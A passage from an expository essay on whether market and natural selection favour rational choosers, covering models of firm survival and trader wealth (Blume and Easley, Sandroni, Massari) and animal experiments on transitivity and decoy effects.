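Competition between firms looks like a better setting for the selection argument, because a confident manner may win over a listener but doesn't lower a firm's costs. Economists used the argument to answer critics who had pointed out that managers lack the information and tools for the profit-maximising calculations that economic theory attributes to firms. Alchian replied in 1950 that this didn't matter, because firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear, however those profits or losses came about (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). A profitable bakery, for example, may have hit on a good price by luck or copied it from a successful rival.

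In 1953 Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that economists may treat firms as maximisers without asking how managers think. He argued that businesses which happen to behave as if they were maximising profit will prosper and expand, and the others will shrink unless someone keeps putting money into them.

Alchian himself claimed only that a firm has to do better than its actual rivals, just as someone can win a race "even if all the competitors loaf". If no firm maximises profit, selection can't favour one that does, so the argument fails at step 1. But Stephen Enke argued a year later that under active competition, only firms that come close to maximum profit can earn enough to stay in business in the long run. That is plausible for bakeries in a large city, but Enke did not extend it to isolated monopolies.

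### Objections to the argument about firms

The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that the comparison with biology leaves out people's intentions. Animals compete because more are born than can survive, whereas firms compete because people start new ones where they expect a profit. The argument therefore relies on the deliberate pursuit of profit, which it was supposed to do without. This is a good objection to the idea that selection alone makes firms behave rationally. It is weaker against Friedman's conclusion, because people can seek profit without being able to calculate the maximum.

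Tjalling Koopmans complained in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should model selection itself, since it leads to maximisation only under certain conditions. Sidney Winter built such models from the 1960s on, later with Richard Nelson. In their model, firms grow by reinvesting what they earn, and profit maximisers eventually dominate. But the model assumes that prices never change and that every firm can use the same technology. Nelson and Winter noted in 1982 that the most profitable way of deciding may depend on market conditions.

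Suppose two bakers both charge 3 for a loaf, which is the most profitable price. One worked it out, and the other has always charged 3. While flour stays cheap, they earn the same profit, so selection favours neither. When a tax doubles the price of flour, the first baker raises her price and the second doesn't. Economists mostly assume profit maximisation to predict how firms will respond to changes like this tax, and the argument is weakest for that use. The second baker may eventually go out of business, but the prediction will be wrong until then. Step 5 fails here because the bakers were never selected for how they respond to expensive flour.

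Size can also protect a badly run firm. Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, finds that the main theories of selection among firms have converged on differences between firms and increasing returns, meaning that a firm's costs per unit fall as it grows. In an industry with strongly increasing returns, a firm that became large through early luck can undersell a better-run rival that is still small.

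### Profit maximisers that fail

Maximising profits can mean different things when profits are uncertain. In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner took it to mean maximising the dividends owners can expect, with later dividends counting for less. They showed that a firm with this aim is virtually certain to fail eventually, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of lasting forever.

An invented firm shows why. Each year it gains 1 unit with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, and it fails if its reserves reach zero. Its owners value a dividend next year at 95% of the same dividend today. The best policy for them is to keep 3 units in reserve and pay out everything above that. Under this policy, three bad years in a row would ruin the firm, and it lasts about 21 years on average. If it started with 3 units and never paid a dividend, its reserves would tend to grow,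 and it would have a 70% chance of never failing. Even if it paid its owners 0.1 units a year, it would have some chance of never failing, because its reserves would still grow on average.

According to Blume and Easley, Dutta and Radner's maximising firms fail for the same reason, since their policy caps the earnings they retain. The firms that last can also attract new investment. If new firms follow varied enough rules, nearly all the firms still in business after a long time will not have maximised profit.

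The owners of the failed firm made no mistake. They wanted dividends and got as much as they could expect. They are like the couple who use contraception reliably and have no descendants. A defender of the selection argument could fairly reply that we should follow the owners rather than the firm, since owners who put their dividends into new businesses may grow rich from a series of firms that all fail. But this reply moves the argument from selection among firms to selection among investors.

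Blume and Easley published a model in 2002 in which prices do respond to what firms do. Firms again grow by reinvesting their earnings. The economy may never settle down. If it does, the remaining firms all maximise profit, but the economy as a whole can still be inefficient. Prices determine which firms earn most, and they depend in turn on which firms have the capital. For example, a method of production that uses a lot of land may be the most profitable while few firms use it, but as those firms expand, rents rise and the advantage disappears. A firm whose method would be the most efficient in the long run can run out of money while prices are unfavourable. So even if Friedman is right that the surviving firms maximise profit, competition may not have produced the results that economists associate with profit maximisation.

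Firms can also raise money from investors. If every investor had accurate expectations and could bet on every outcome, none would fund a firm that failed to maximise, and such firms would never open. If some investors are mistaken, badly run firms can last as long as those investors have money to lose. So the argument about firms depends partly on whether people with inaccurate beliefs lose their wealth in markets.

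### A market in coin tosses

In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner argued that people who forecast share prices better than others grow richer, which gives their forecasts more influence on prices and moves prices closer to the true values. Economists now call this the market selection hypothesis, the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with accurate beliefs until only those traders influence prices. Many economists credit it to Friedman, but Blume and Easley (2006) say in *The Market Organism* that this is incorrect. In this literature a trader "survives" if her share of total wealth does not shrink to zero in the long run.

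The simplest case is a complete market, which has a ticket for each possible outcome. Suppose someone tosses a coin every period. A heads ticket pays 1 unit if the coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays 1 unit if it lands tails. Each trader consumes part of her wealth and spends the rest on tickets. She has logarithmic utility, so doubling her consumption is worth the same to her however much she already consumes.

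If she thinks heads has probability $q$ and puts a share $a$ of her savings into heads tickets, the part of her expected utility that depends on $a$ is proportional to

$$q \ln a + (1-q)\ln(1-a),$$

which is greatest when $a = q$. So she divides her money in proportion to her probabilities, whatever the tickets cost.

Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, and Ben believes the coin is fair. Each spends 100 units. Ann puts 60 into heads and 40 into tails, and Ben puts 50 into each. Of the 200 units, 110 are on heads, so a heads ticket costs 0.55 and a tails ticket 0.45. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets 60/0.55 ≈ 109 units and Ben gets 91. If it lands tails, Ann gets 89 and Ben 111.

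Ann's wealth relative to Ben's therefore rises by a factor of 1.2 after heads, which is 0.6/0.5, and falls to 0.8 of its size after tails, which is 0.4/0.5. Prices don't affect these factors, because both traders pay the same ones. In general, if $w$ is a trader's wealth, $s$ the share of it that she saves, and $q(x)$ the probability she gave to the outcome $x$ that occurred, then

$$\frac{w_A'}{w_B'} = \frac{s_A}{s_B} \times \frac{q_A(x)}{q_B(x)} \times \frac{w_A}{w_B},$$

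where the dashes mark wealth in the next period.

If Ann and Ben save equally, the logarithm of their relative wealth changes by an average of

$$0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.0201$$

per toss. Ann's wealth therefore grows about 2% faster than Ben's, and doubles relative to his about every 34 tosses. Luck matters at first. If they start equal, Ben is still the richer of the two after 100 tosses with a probability of about 18%. After 1,000 tosses, that probability is below one in a thousand.

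But Ben wins in the long run if his saving rate is more than about 2% higher than Ann's. If she saves 95% of her wealth each period and he saves 98%, his wealth doubles relative to hers about every 63 tosses. Eventually he owns nearly everything, even if he never corrects his belief about the coin, and a heads ticket costs 0.50 when it should cost 0.60. Ann hasn't reasoned badly by consuming more, since how much she values the present is a matter of taste.

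### Wealth shares and Bayes's rule

A Bayesian updates her beliefs by multiplying the probability of each theory by the probability that the theory gave to what happened, then rescaling so that the total is 1. When all traders save at the same rate, their wealth shares change in exactly this way. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, conclude that prices follow the predictions of a Bayesian who started with the traders' wealth shares as her probabilities for their theories.

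This result is impressive because no trader in the market needs to learn anything. But a Bayesian can only choose among the theories she started with. If nobody believes that heads has a probability of 60%, the trader whose belief is closest by the measure of relative growth used above takes over, and the price stays wrong. Selection can even make prices worse. Suppose one trader believes 50%, another believes 70%, and they are equally rich. A heads ticket then costs 0.60, which is the correct price. Believing 70% is slightly more harmful than believing 50%, so the trader who believes 50% eventually owns everything and the price falls to 0.50, although luck outweighs the difference between them for tens of thousands of tosses. Massari, in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, makes the general point that by selecting the single most accurate trader, a market loses the accuracy it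 could gain from opposite errors that cancel out.

All the traders in these examples satisfy the consistency axioms, including the ones who lose everything. Blume and Easley show that any sequence of forecasts fits some set of beliefs that a trader updates by Bayes's rule. So the models support selection for accuracy but not for consistency. In 2008, Scott Condie studied traders who break the axioms. When the odds are unknown, these traders consider a set of probabilities and prepare for the worst of them. If the economy's total wealth is certain, they can survive by holding a safe mixture of assets and refusing to bet. If total wealth is risky, traders with accurate beliefs drive them out, provided the true probabilities lie well inside the set they consider.

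### What the theorems prove

Blume and Easley found in 1992 that the most accurate trader need not come out ahead if all traders save at the same rate and none of them divides her money as Ann does. Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A bold trader who knows the true odds might put 69% of her stake on heads and the rest on tails, while a trader with logarithmic utility who wrongly believes the chance of heads is 55% puts 55% on heads and the rest on tails. Both strategies are rational given the traders' tastes and beliefs, but if both traders reinvest everything, the bold trader's money grows at a geometric mean rate of only about 0.2% per toss, and the mistaken trader's at 1.5%.

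The results change when traders also choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, every trader who survives has correct expectations. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every complete market in which total wealth stays within fixed limits. Traders' attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

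The main step of the proof is short. In a complete market, each trader can buy consumption for any particular sequence of tosses. She buys more of it until the value to her of one more unit, weighted by how probable she thinks the sequence is, matches the price. Let $c$ be her consumption, $u'(c)$ the value of one more unit, and $p$ the probability she gives to the sequence that occurs. For two equally patient traders,

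$$\frac{u_B'(c_B)}{u_A'(c_A)} = k\,\frac{p_A}{p_B},$$

where $k$ is a constant. If Ann's beliefs are more accurate, $p_A/p_B$ grows without limit as the tosses continue. Ann can't consume more than there is, so $u_A'(c_A)$ can't fall to zero. One more unit must therefore become infinitely valuable to Ben, and that happens only if his consumption shrinks to nothing. The argument works for any attitude to risk as long as the last crumb of consumption is infinitely valuable.

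Ben loses everything through trades he makes willingly. He thinks long sequences in which 60% of tosses are heads are practically impossible, so he trades his consumption in those cases for Ann's in the cases he expects.

When traders differ in patience, a number that Blume and Easley call the survival index replaces this comparison. If $\beta$ is the weight a trader gives to next period's utility and $D$ is the average growth that she loses through inaccuracy, the index is

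$$\ln \beta - D.$$

For Ben, $D$ is 0.0201. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market vanishes.

### Traders who learn or copy

Blume and Easley's 2006 results also cover some traders who revise their beliefs, as real traders do. Traders who use Bayes's rule and give the truth some probability from the start do better than comparable traders who learn in other ways. Among Bayesians, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate do better. Suppose Ann assumes that coin tosses are independent and has to learn only how often the coin lands heads. Carol also allows for the possibility that each toss depends on the one before, so she has two quantities to learn. If the tosses are in fact independent, both eventually reach the right belief, but Carol learns more slowly. Ann's wealth relative to Carol's grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses,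 which means a factor on the order of 100 after 10,000 tosses, and Carol's share of their wealth approaches zero.

Most people would not call Carol less reasonable than Ann. If the tosses had depended on each other, Ann would never have learned it and would have lost her money much faster. Selection in this market favours whoever began with the narrowest assumptions that happened to be true. Massari responded to the 2006 paper in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2013), and has since pointed out that the paper's way of comparing beliefs can give wrong answers when differences are this small.

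One of those cases concerns imitation, which Alchian had counted among the ways a firm could succeed without good reasoning. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, considers a trader who always adopts the beliefs of whoever has been most successful so far, as some internet brokers let their clients do. Suppose the coin is fair, one trader believes that heads has a probability of 60%, and another believes 40%. They are equally wrong, so the lead keeps changing. The imitator switches only after the lead has changed, so he still holds the old leader's beliefs on the toss that changes it. That toss multiplies the new leader's stake by 0.6 and the imitator's by 0.4, so he loses a third of his wealth relative to the leader at every change. After ten changes he has less than 2% of what he would have had if he had kept level with the leader, even though trading costs him nothing.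 The price of a heads ticket keeps swinging between almost 0.40 and almost 0.60.

Better information helps a trader only if prices don't already reveal it. In *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, Mailath and Sandroni (2000) studied traders who gather information in different ways, and found that both the quality of their information and the amount of noise in the economy affect who survives. In a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba, informed traders have to pay for their information, and uninformed traders, who avoid that cost, do not disappear.

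### How long it takes

Few investors make a mistake as large as Ben's and have the chance to bet on it every day. A more typical error is to misjudge the average return on shares. If yearly returns follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a trader with logarithmic utility is wrong about the average by $m$, she falls behind an accurate trader at a rate of about

$$\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

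a year. For an error of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation of 20, this is 0.5% a year. The accurate trader's relative wealth then takes about 139 years to double, and about 1,840 years to go from 1% of the total to 99%. In a 2008 paper on natural selection in financial markets, Hongjun Yan also concluded that it works very slowly.

This slowness follows from the match with Bayes's rule. A trader loses wealth at the same rate as evidence accumulates against her belief. An error that any careful person could detect within a year ruins her quickly, but one that would take a century of data to detect takes about a century to do her much harm. So selection is slowest to remove the errors that traders are least able to correct by learning, which are the errors for which a defender of the hypothesis most needs selection.

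The models also assume that traders live forever and no new ones arrive. Suppose instead that 2% of all wealth passes to newcomers every year, through inheritance or new savings, and that half of it goes to people who share the mistaken belief. With a disadvantage of 0.5% a year, people with that belief eventually hold about 44% of total wealth, compared with 50% if there were no selection. Step 4 requires selection to remove bad reasoners faster than new ones appear, and here it is far too slow.

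### Mistakes that lead people to save more

When accurate traders lose, saving is often the reason. In a complete market, Ann can profit from Ben's mistake by betting against him. If the market offers no bet on the outcome they disagree about, she can't, and his mistake may even help him. Blume and Easley give an example in which two traders buy the same asset, which doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, and the other is sure that it triples.

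Both traders care about the future in the same way, and with the tastes that Blume and Easley chose, people save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths. They earn the same return, so the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth in the first period, she has about 2.5% of their combined wealth by the tenth. If tickets on the asset's return existed, the optimist would bet on his belief and lose.

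Optimism doesn't always have this effect. With logarithmic utility, the two traders would save equally. Traders who dislike uneven consumption more than logarithmic utility implies would save less if they expected a higher return, because they would already feel richer, and pessimists would then have the advantage. Blume and Easley point out that their example is contrived, but it is meant only to show that accuracy isn't enough when traders cannot bet on what they know. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found in 2006 that a market where traders can hold only money and one risky asset can drive out even a patient trader with correct beliefs.

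Growth changes the result for a similar reason. In the proof above, Ann's consumption could not exceed a fixed limit. If total wealth grows without limit, that step fails, and tastes can decide who survives. Let $\gamma$ measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value to a trader as she gets richer, with $\gamma = 1$ for logarithmic utility, and let $g$ be the economy's growth rate. For traders whose $\gamma$ is constant, the survival index that Blume and Easley derive is equivalent to

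$$\ln \beta - D - \gamma g.$$

Suppose the economy grows by 2% per toss, and that Ann's $\gamma$ is 3 and Ben's is 1. The last term lowers Ann's index by 0.06 and Ben's by 0.02. That gap of 0.04 is about twice what Ben loses by misjudging the coin, so he ends up with nearly everything. Ann loses out because she prefers smooth consumption. She expects to be richer later, when extra consumption will be worth little to her, so she consumes more now. Economists usually call $\gamma$ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley note that the same thing would happen in an economy without any risk.

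The traders in Yan's 2008 model had different tastes. In *Market Selection* (2009), Kogan, Ross and colleagues gave both traders the same tastes but different beliefs, and found that the more accurate trader takes over in a complete market if either total wealth or relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, stays within limits. If $\gamma$ rises without limit as people get richer, the inaccurate trader may keep her share. People with a very high $\gamma$ avoid large bets, so even a serious disagreement moves little wealth between them.

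A further exception arises under recursive preferences, which allow a person's dislike of risk to differ from her dislike of uneven consumption over time. In the standard description of tastes, $\gamma$ stands for both. Someone whose tastes lead her to save more when she sees a bargain therefore also bets more boldly, and in the theorems the losses from bold betting prevent the extra saving from keeping an inaccurate trader in the market. Jaroslav Borovička showed in 2020 that this result no longer holds in general under recursive preferences. Suppose Ben has become so poor that Ann's beliefs determine the prices. A tails ticket costs 0.40, and he thinks it is worth 0.50. If he cares little about when he consumes but dislikes risk, he may save a lot to exploit the apparent bargain while betting only modestly on it. In Borovička's model both traders can then survive, or the less accurate one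 can take over.

### Noise traders

Financial economists call someone who trades on worthless information a "noise trader". In 1990 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that noise traders can earn a higher average return than accurate traders, because they take more risk. But traders with a higher average return can still have a lower geometric mean growth, and their model fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it couldn't show whether noise traders would last.

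In 1991 the same economists examined whether noise traders survive. In their model, noise traders underestimate how risky individual assets are, and each puts too much into a few of them. Most do badly, but the economists argued that a small, lucky minority would grow rich fast enough to raise the whole group's share of wealth.

Blume and Easley objected that this holds only with infinitely many traders. Suppose 1,024 overconfident traders each stake all their money every year on a separate coin toss that either triples it or wipes it out. The group's wealth grows by half each year on average, but about half of the remaining traders go bankrupt each year. After ten years there is probably about one left, with 59,049 times her starting wealth, and she is likely to go bankrupt within another year or two. Doubling the number of traders lets the group last only about one more year, so any finite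 group eventually goes bankrupt.

Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but their long run is also infinite. If overconfident traders take milder risks than these, a large group of them could, through luck, increase its share of wealth for much longer before that share fell. The 1991 model also took prices as given. If noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and accurate traders could profit by betting against them.

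### Right prices without accurate traders

Economists care about the market selection hypothesis mainly because it would explain why prices are right. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, describes a market in which prices end up right even though every accurate trader vanishes.

An urn starts with one red ball and one white one. In each period someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. Skilled traders see what is in the urn before every draw, so they know the true odds. Each unskilled trader has a fixed belief about the chance of red, which is wrong because the odds keep changing. There is an unskilled trader for every possible belief between 0 and 1.

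As the urn fills, the proportion of red balls settles at a level that nobody could have predicted at the start, but that some unskilled trader has believed in all along. As he and traders with similar beliefs grow rich, wealth within the unskilled group shifts in the same way as the beliefs of a Bayesian learning about the urn. The group as a whole is therefore as accurate as the skilled traders. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the group also saves more, because each unskilled trader expects high returns in the cases that he alone thinks likely. In Massari's model the skilled traders' share then shrinks to zero. With $\gamma = 1/2$ it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of draws.

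Like the 1991 argument about noise traders, the result requires infinitely many traders, but a fairly small number can come close to it for a long time. Suppose there are 99 unskilled traders, with beliefs of 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. One of them is always within about half a percentage point of the level at which the urn settles. If that level is near 50%, a trader who is off by half a point takes about 14,000 draws to lose half his wealth relative to an accurate trader.

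Leonid Kogan and his co-authors found in 2006 that inaccurate traders can also keep affecting prices after their share of wealth has shrunk to nothing. In their model people consume only at the end, and according to Massari prices can stay wrong if these traders are overconfident about assets that pay only in extremely unlikely events. Someone who spends a thousandth of all wealth on insurance against a catastrophe can still raise its price if hardly anyone else wants it. Kogan and his co-authors therefore treat survival and influence on prices as separate questions.

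Massari's urn is the more troubling case for the selection argument. The richest trader in this market has never learned anything, yet an economist who looked only at prices would conclude that the traders were well informed, as Friedman concluded that firms behave like maximisers. The trader would be wrong again if he applied the same belief to another urn, so the market's accuracy does not support step 5.

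### A model in which the two kinds of trader coexist

Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, proposes another reason why poor reasoners might last, which is that the two kinds of trader benefit from each other. Disciplined traders profit from the wrong prices that others create. Traders who rely on emotion and rules of thumb gain because the disciplined ones keep prices closer to true values and are there to trade with. If $x$ is the share of disciplined traders, their fitness and that of the others are

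$$\pi_R = a + b(1-x) - \kappa_R, \qquad \pi_N = c + dx - \kappa_N,$$

where $a$ and $c$ are basic returns, $b$ and $d$ measure how much each kind gains from the other, and $\kappa_R$ and $\kappa_N$ are their costs, such as fees and the effort of analysis. Under replicator dynamics the shares stop changing when the two are equally fit, at

$$x^* = \frac{(a + b - c) - (\kappa_R - \kappa_N)}{b + d}.$$

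In Zhang's example, $a = c = 1$, $b = 1$, $d = 0.6$, and disciplined trading costs 0.4 more than trading by rules of thumb. Disciplined traders then settle at 37.5% of the market, whatever their starting share. If automated trading removed the extra cost, their share would rise to 62.5%. Rule-of-thumb traders would disappear only if disciplined trading became 0.6 cheaper than theirs. If the two kinds of trader instead harm each other, so that $b + d$ is negative, the equilibrium share can become a threshold. Disciplined traders then take over if they start above it and disappear if they start below it.

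The model assumes these payoffs and does not derive them from trading. It contains no prices, and Zhang has not yet compared it with data. Blume and Easley had complained in 2008 that papers of this type adopt replicator dynamics mainly because it is traditional in game theory, without showing that wealth or imitation in markets follows it.

The assumption about who gains from whom also needs more defence. If disciplined traders gain only what the others lose, then their gain of $b(1-x)$ each costs every other trader $bx$. That alone would make $d$ equal to $-b$, so $b + d$ would be zero. The difference in fitness would then be the same at every $x$, and one kind would eliminate the other, as Friedman expected. In Zhang's example, the presence of disciplined traders would have to be worth $1.6x$ to each of the other traders, before subtracting their losses to the disciplined ones. Better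 prices and easier trading are worth something to people who buy shares for their pensions and seldom trade, but it is hard to believe that they are worth more than the losses to someone who trades every day on rumours.

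## Experiments on animals

Animals inherit much of their way of choosing from ancestors that survived and bred, so their choices can help show what selection produces. If step 5 is right in the economist's sense, those choices should be transitive, and adding a third option should not change an animal's preference between the first two. Experimenters have tested this on organisms from monkeys to slime moulds. Other researchers have bred animals to learn better, or followed good and bad learners in the wild, to find out whether better reasoning leads to more offspring.

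### Jays and worms

In the autumn of 1997, a biologist in Algonquin Park, Ontario, let twelve semi-tame grey jays fetch raisins from two wire-mesh tubes. Jays store food for the winter, and they presumably feel less safe the deeper they have to hop into a tube. The three options were one raisin 28 cm inside, two 42 cm inside, and three 56 cm inside. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options.

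On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71% of the time, and two over three 82% of the time. Birds that cautious about going deeper should have chosen one raisin over three at least as often, but the jays did so only 48% of the time. They may have followed a simple rule, such as going deeper for two extra raisins but not for one.

This breaks transitivity, but it is not a full cycle. Only five of the twelve jays chose three raisins over one more than half the time, and none did so clearly once we allow for the number of birds tested. A trader could still profit from a bird that was indifferent between one raisin and three by swapping its one raisin for three at no charge, then charging it to move to two and again to move back to one.

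Full cycles do occur in a much simpler animal, the worm *C. elegans*. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with a different option on each side, and counted how many went each way. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, which were various doses of seven attractive chemicals plus a neutral liquid. In more than 85% of pairs, most worms went to the option that attracted them more strongly when offered alone. But at certain doses the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

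A majority can have cyclic preferences even if every member has a consistent ranking, so Iwanir and colleagues tested for this. They took the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl and had them choose again. Most now went to diacetyl, so these worms were not a minority with a different ranking. The cause was in the worms' sense of smell. A moderate amount of diacetyl in the air made trimethylthiazole repel the worms instead of attracting them, but trimethylthiazole had no such effect on their response to diacetyl. The researchers traced this difference to particular sensory neurons.

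This violation is real but uncommon. Among the 243 sets of three different chemicals that Iwanir and colleagues could classify with confidence, 3% formed a full cycle, and they had to adjust the doses to get a reliable one. Trimethylthiazole smells different to the worm when diacetyl is near, so a defender of consistency could say that the worm is choosing between different options each time. Describing the options this way preserves the axiom, but it doesn't show that the worm chooses well, because the worm gets the same chemical however it smells.

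### Frogs and decoys

Car dealers sometimes show a customer a third car that is clearly worse than one of the first two, to make that one look better. Psychologists call the third car a decoy. UT Austin's *Froggy Went a Courtin'* describes how Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan tested decoys on female túngara frogs. They put each female in a dark, soundproof room and played males' mating calls from different speakers. A female shows her choice by approaching a speaker.

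*Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs* (2015) tests whether females' choices satisfy regularity, a weak form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Regularity requires that adding an option never increases the share of choosers who pick any existing option.

| Calls the females heard | Most popular | Second | Third | Females tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and C | A (84%) | C (16%) | – | 90 |
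| Only B and C | B (69%) | C (31%) | – | 90 |
| Only A and B | B (63%) | A (37%) | – | 118 |
| All three, within reach | A (55%) | B (28%) | C (17%) | 40 |
| All three, with C out of reach on the ceiling | A (61%) | B (39%) | – | 79 |

The choices between pairs consistently ranked B first, A second and C last. But when C was also calling, more females chose A than B. Only 40 females heard all three calls from speakers they could reach, so the last row is stronger evidence.

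In *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, Natenzon (2015) argued that a rational frog might do the same if some calls are easier to compare than others. Three calls can be ranked in six ways. If a frog can tell only that A is better than C, three rankings remain, and A is best in two of them. She should therefore choose A, even if B is actually better. On this account, the decoy, C, changes her choice because it gives her information, as the offer of cocaine did in Sen's example.

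We can use the frogs' error rates to check how much of the effect Natenzon's explanation accounts for. Suppose a female gets one hint about each pair of calls, each hint is as reliable as the real females were with that pair alone, and the hints err independently. If she treats all six rankings as equally likely at first and combines the hints perfectly, she will choose A 48% of the time, B 43% and C 9%. So the decoy can reverse a rational frog's preference, but by less than it did in the experiment. With C out of reach, the same calculation gives an almost even split between A and B, while 61% of the real frogs chose A. The explanation seems to account for part of the effect, at least in this simple form.

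Lea suggested that a female who has to choose quickly because predators are nearby may do well with a rule such as avoiding the most extreme option. The experiment used loudspeakers in place of males, so there were no offspring to measure, and it cannot show whether such a rule reduces fitness.

Even an organism without a brain can be sensitive to decoys. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, gave slime moulds a choice of foods that differed in quality and in how much light fell on them, because slime moulds avoid light. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that they had no preference between 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in bright light. Their choices between pairs of foods were transitive. But when Latty and Beekman added a worse third food, starved slime moulds chose one of the original foods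 much more often than before, according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*

Slime moulds show the decoy effect too, so explanations that appeal to human concerns, such as protecting one's self-image or pleasing a salesman, can't cover every case. A system that chooses by comparing options with one another may simply be easy to build.

### Hunger

A woman who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner and ice cream to lamb afterwards is not inconsistent, because she is no longer hungry. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik pointed out that hunger can change in the same way by accident in animal experiments. An experimenter can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them many times. If it eats more while learning about one set of options than about another, it will be less hungry when the test begins.

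*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports experiments in which starlings chose between a large portion of food after a long wait and a small portion after a short wait. Both options gave the same amount of food per second of waiting. Two decoys gave half as much food per second. One was a large portion with an even longer wait, and the other was an even smaller portion with a short wait. Each feeding opportunity came a minute after the last, so how much a bird ate in a session depended more on portion size than on waiting time. Birds that trained with the large decoy therefore ate more.

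The researchers first left out the decoys and gave the starlings extra food to imitate the difference in intake. The birds preferred the large portion more strongly when they had eaten less. Next, they trained two groups of six birds with the decoys. In one group they let food intake vary, and the birds' choices appeared to break both regularity and a stricter form of independence. In the other they equalized intake with extra food, and the violations disappeared. When they compared choices with and without a decoy after the same training, so that hunger was the same, the decoy had no effect in either group.

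An experiment with six birds in each group can easily miss a small effect, and some of the apparent violations were only just statistically significant. But the experiment without decoys shows that hunger alone can shift preferences in the way others had attributed to irrationality.

Schuck-Paim and her colleagues applied this idea to two earlier studies. In one, some grey jays first chose between one raisin and three, while others could get only one raisin each time. All the birds then chose between one raisin near the entrance of a tube and three raisins deeper inside, where the risk was greater. The second group chose the three raisins more often. But the first group had already stored about 62 raisins per bird, and the second only about 25, so the second group had more to gain from extra food.

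In the other study, hummingbirds more strongly preferred the flower with the higher rate of energy gain when a poor third flower was present. The first two flowers gave 92 and 82 joules per second, and the third gave about 60. If the birds made a fifth of their visits to the poor flower and split the rest equally between the other two, their average gain would fall from 87 joules per second to 81.5. They might then have been hungry enough to choose more carefully. Schuck-Paim and her colleagues said that someone would have to check this before calling the birds irrational.

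The 1997 jay experiment is harder to explain this way. Judging by the birds' average choices, each jay collected about 109 raisins when choosing between two and three, and about 102 when choosing between one and three. Although those hoards were nearly the same size, the birds usually rejected three raisins in the first case and took them about half the time in the second. When choosing between one and two, they collected only about 65. If small hoards make jays bold, as the explanation of the other experiment assumes, they should have been boldest here, but they were cautious. The order of the tests also varied from bird to bird, so an earlier test cannot account for the average result.

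Hunger also can't explain the worms' cycle, because Iwanir and colleagues raised genetically identical worms under the same conditions. The female frogs were choosing mates and ate nothing during the test. The slime moulds that changed their preference had all been starved. So hunger doesn't explain the violations in jays, worms, frogs or slime moulds, although the frogs' choices may partly reflect sensible guesswork. Schuck-Paim and her colleagues did not claim that hunger accounts for every reported violation.

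### More food that monkeys did not want

If a monkey likes raisins and also eats cereal, it should like a raisin with a bit of cereal at least as much as the raisin alone. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025) had each of twelve capuchins choose between its favourite food and the same food plus a piece of something it liked less. Choices were either 10 or 30 seconds apart.

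As a group, the monkeys preferred the larger option, a pair of foods, in every condition. When the second food was nearly as good as the first, the median monkey chose the pair about 90% of the time. When the second food was much worse, this fell to 62% with the short interval and 73% with the long one. Eight of the twelve monkeys then had no clear preference with the short interval, and five had none with the long one.

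A monkey that showed "no clear preference" may still have had a weak one. Each monkey made 60 choices in each condition, so one that took the larger option 58% of the time would be hard to distinguish from one that chose at random. The effect of the interval also suggests a sensible reason for refusing food, since a monkey that is still chewing a less appealing piece of cereal may be late for the next raisin.

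The monkeys did value the poorer food when it was the only food on offer, and nearly always took two pieces of it over one. But adding a piece of it to a favourite food hardly mattered to some monkeys. This suggests that they value foods by comparison, although it doesn't violate transitivity. D'Onofrio and colleagues also suggest that the monkeys may have been balancing nutrients, in which case more food is not always better.

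### Animals that choose consistently

Some animals pass tests of rational choice. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017), Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues placed single male fruit flies with two females from different inbred lines and recorded which female each male mated with. They tested all 45 pairings of ten lines and report that choices were transitive in 95% of sets of three lines, compared with about 75% expected from random choices. A repeat with new males also gave 95%, and males from an unrelated strain gave 99%. Males that could not see the females, or could not detect some of their chemical signals, still chose transitively. Males deprived of both senses hardly mated.

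Arbuthnott and colleagues tested each male only once, because mating might change his later behavior. Their results therefore describe the group's majority choices, which can be transitive even if many individuals' choices are not. Averaging made language models look more consistent than they were in the same way. Arbuthnott and colleagues reply that two unrelated strains made similar choices, which is some evidence that individual males share the ranking, but it doesn't show that any single male would choose consistently if tested on every pair.

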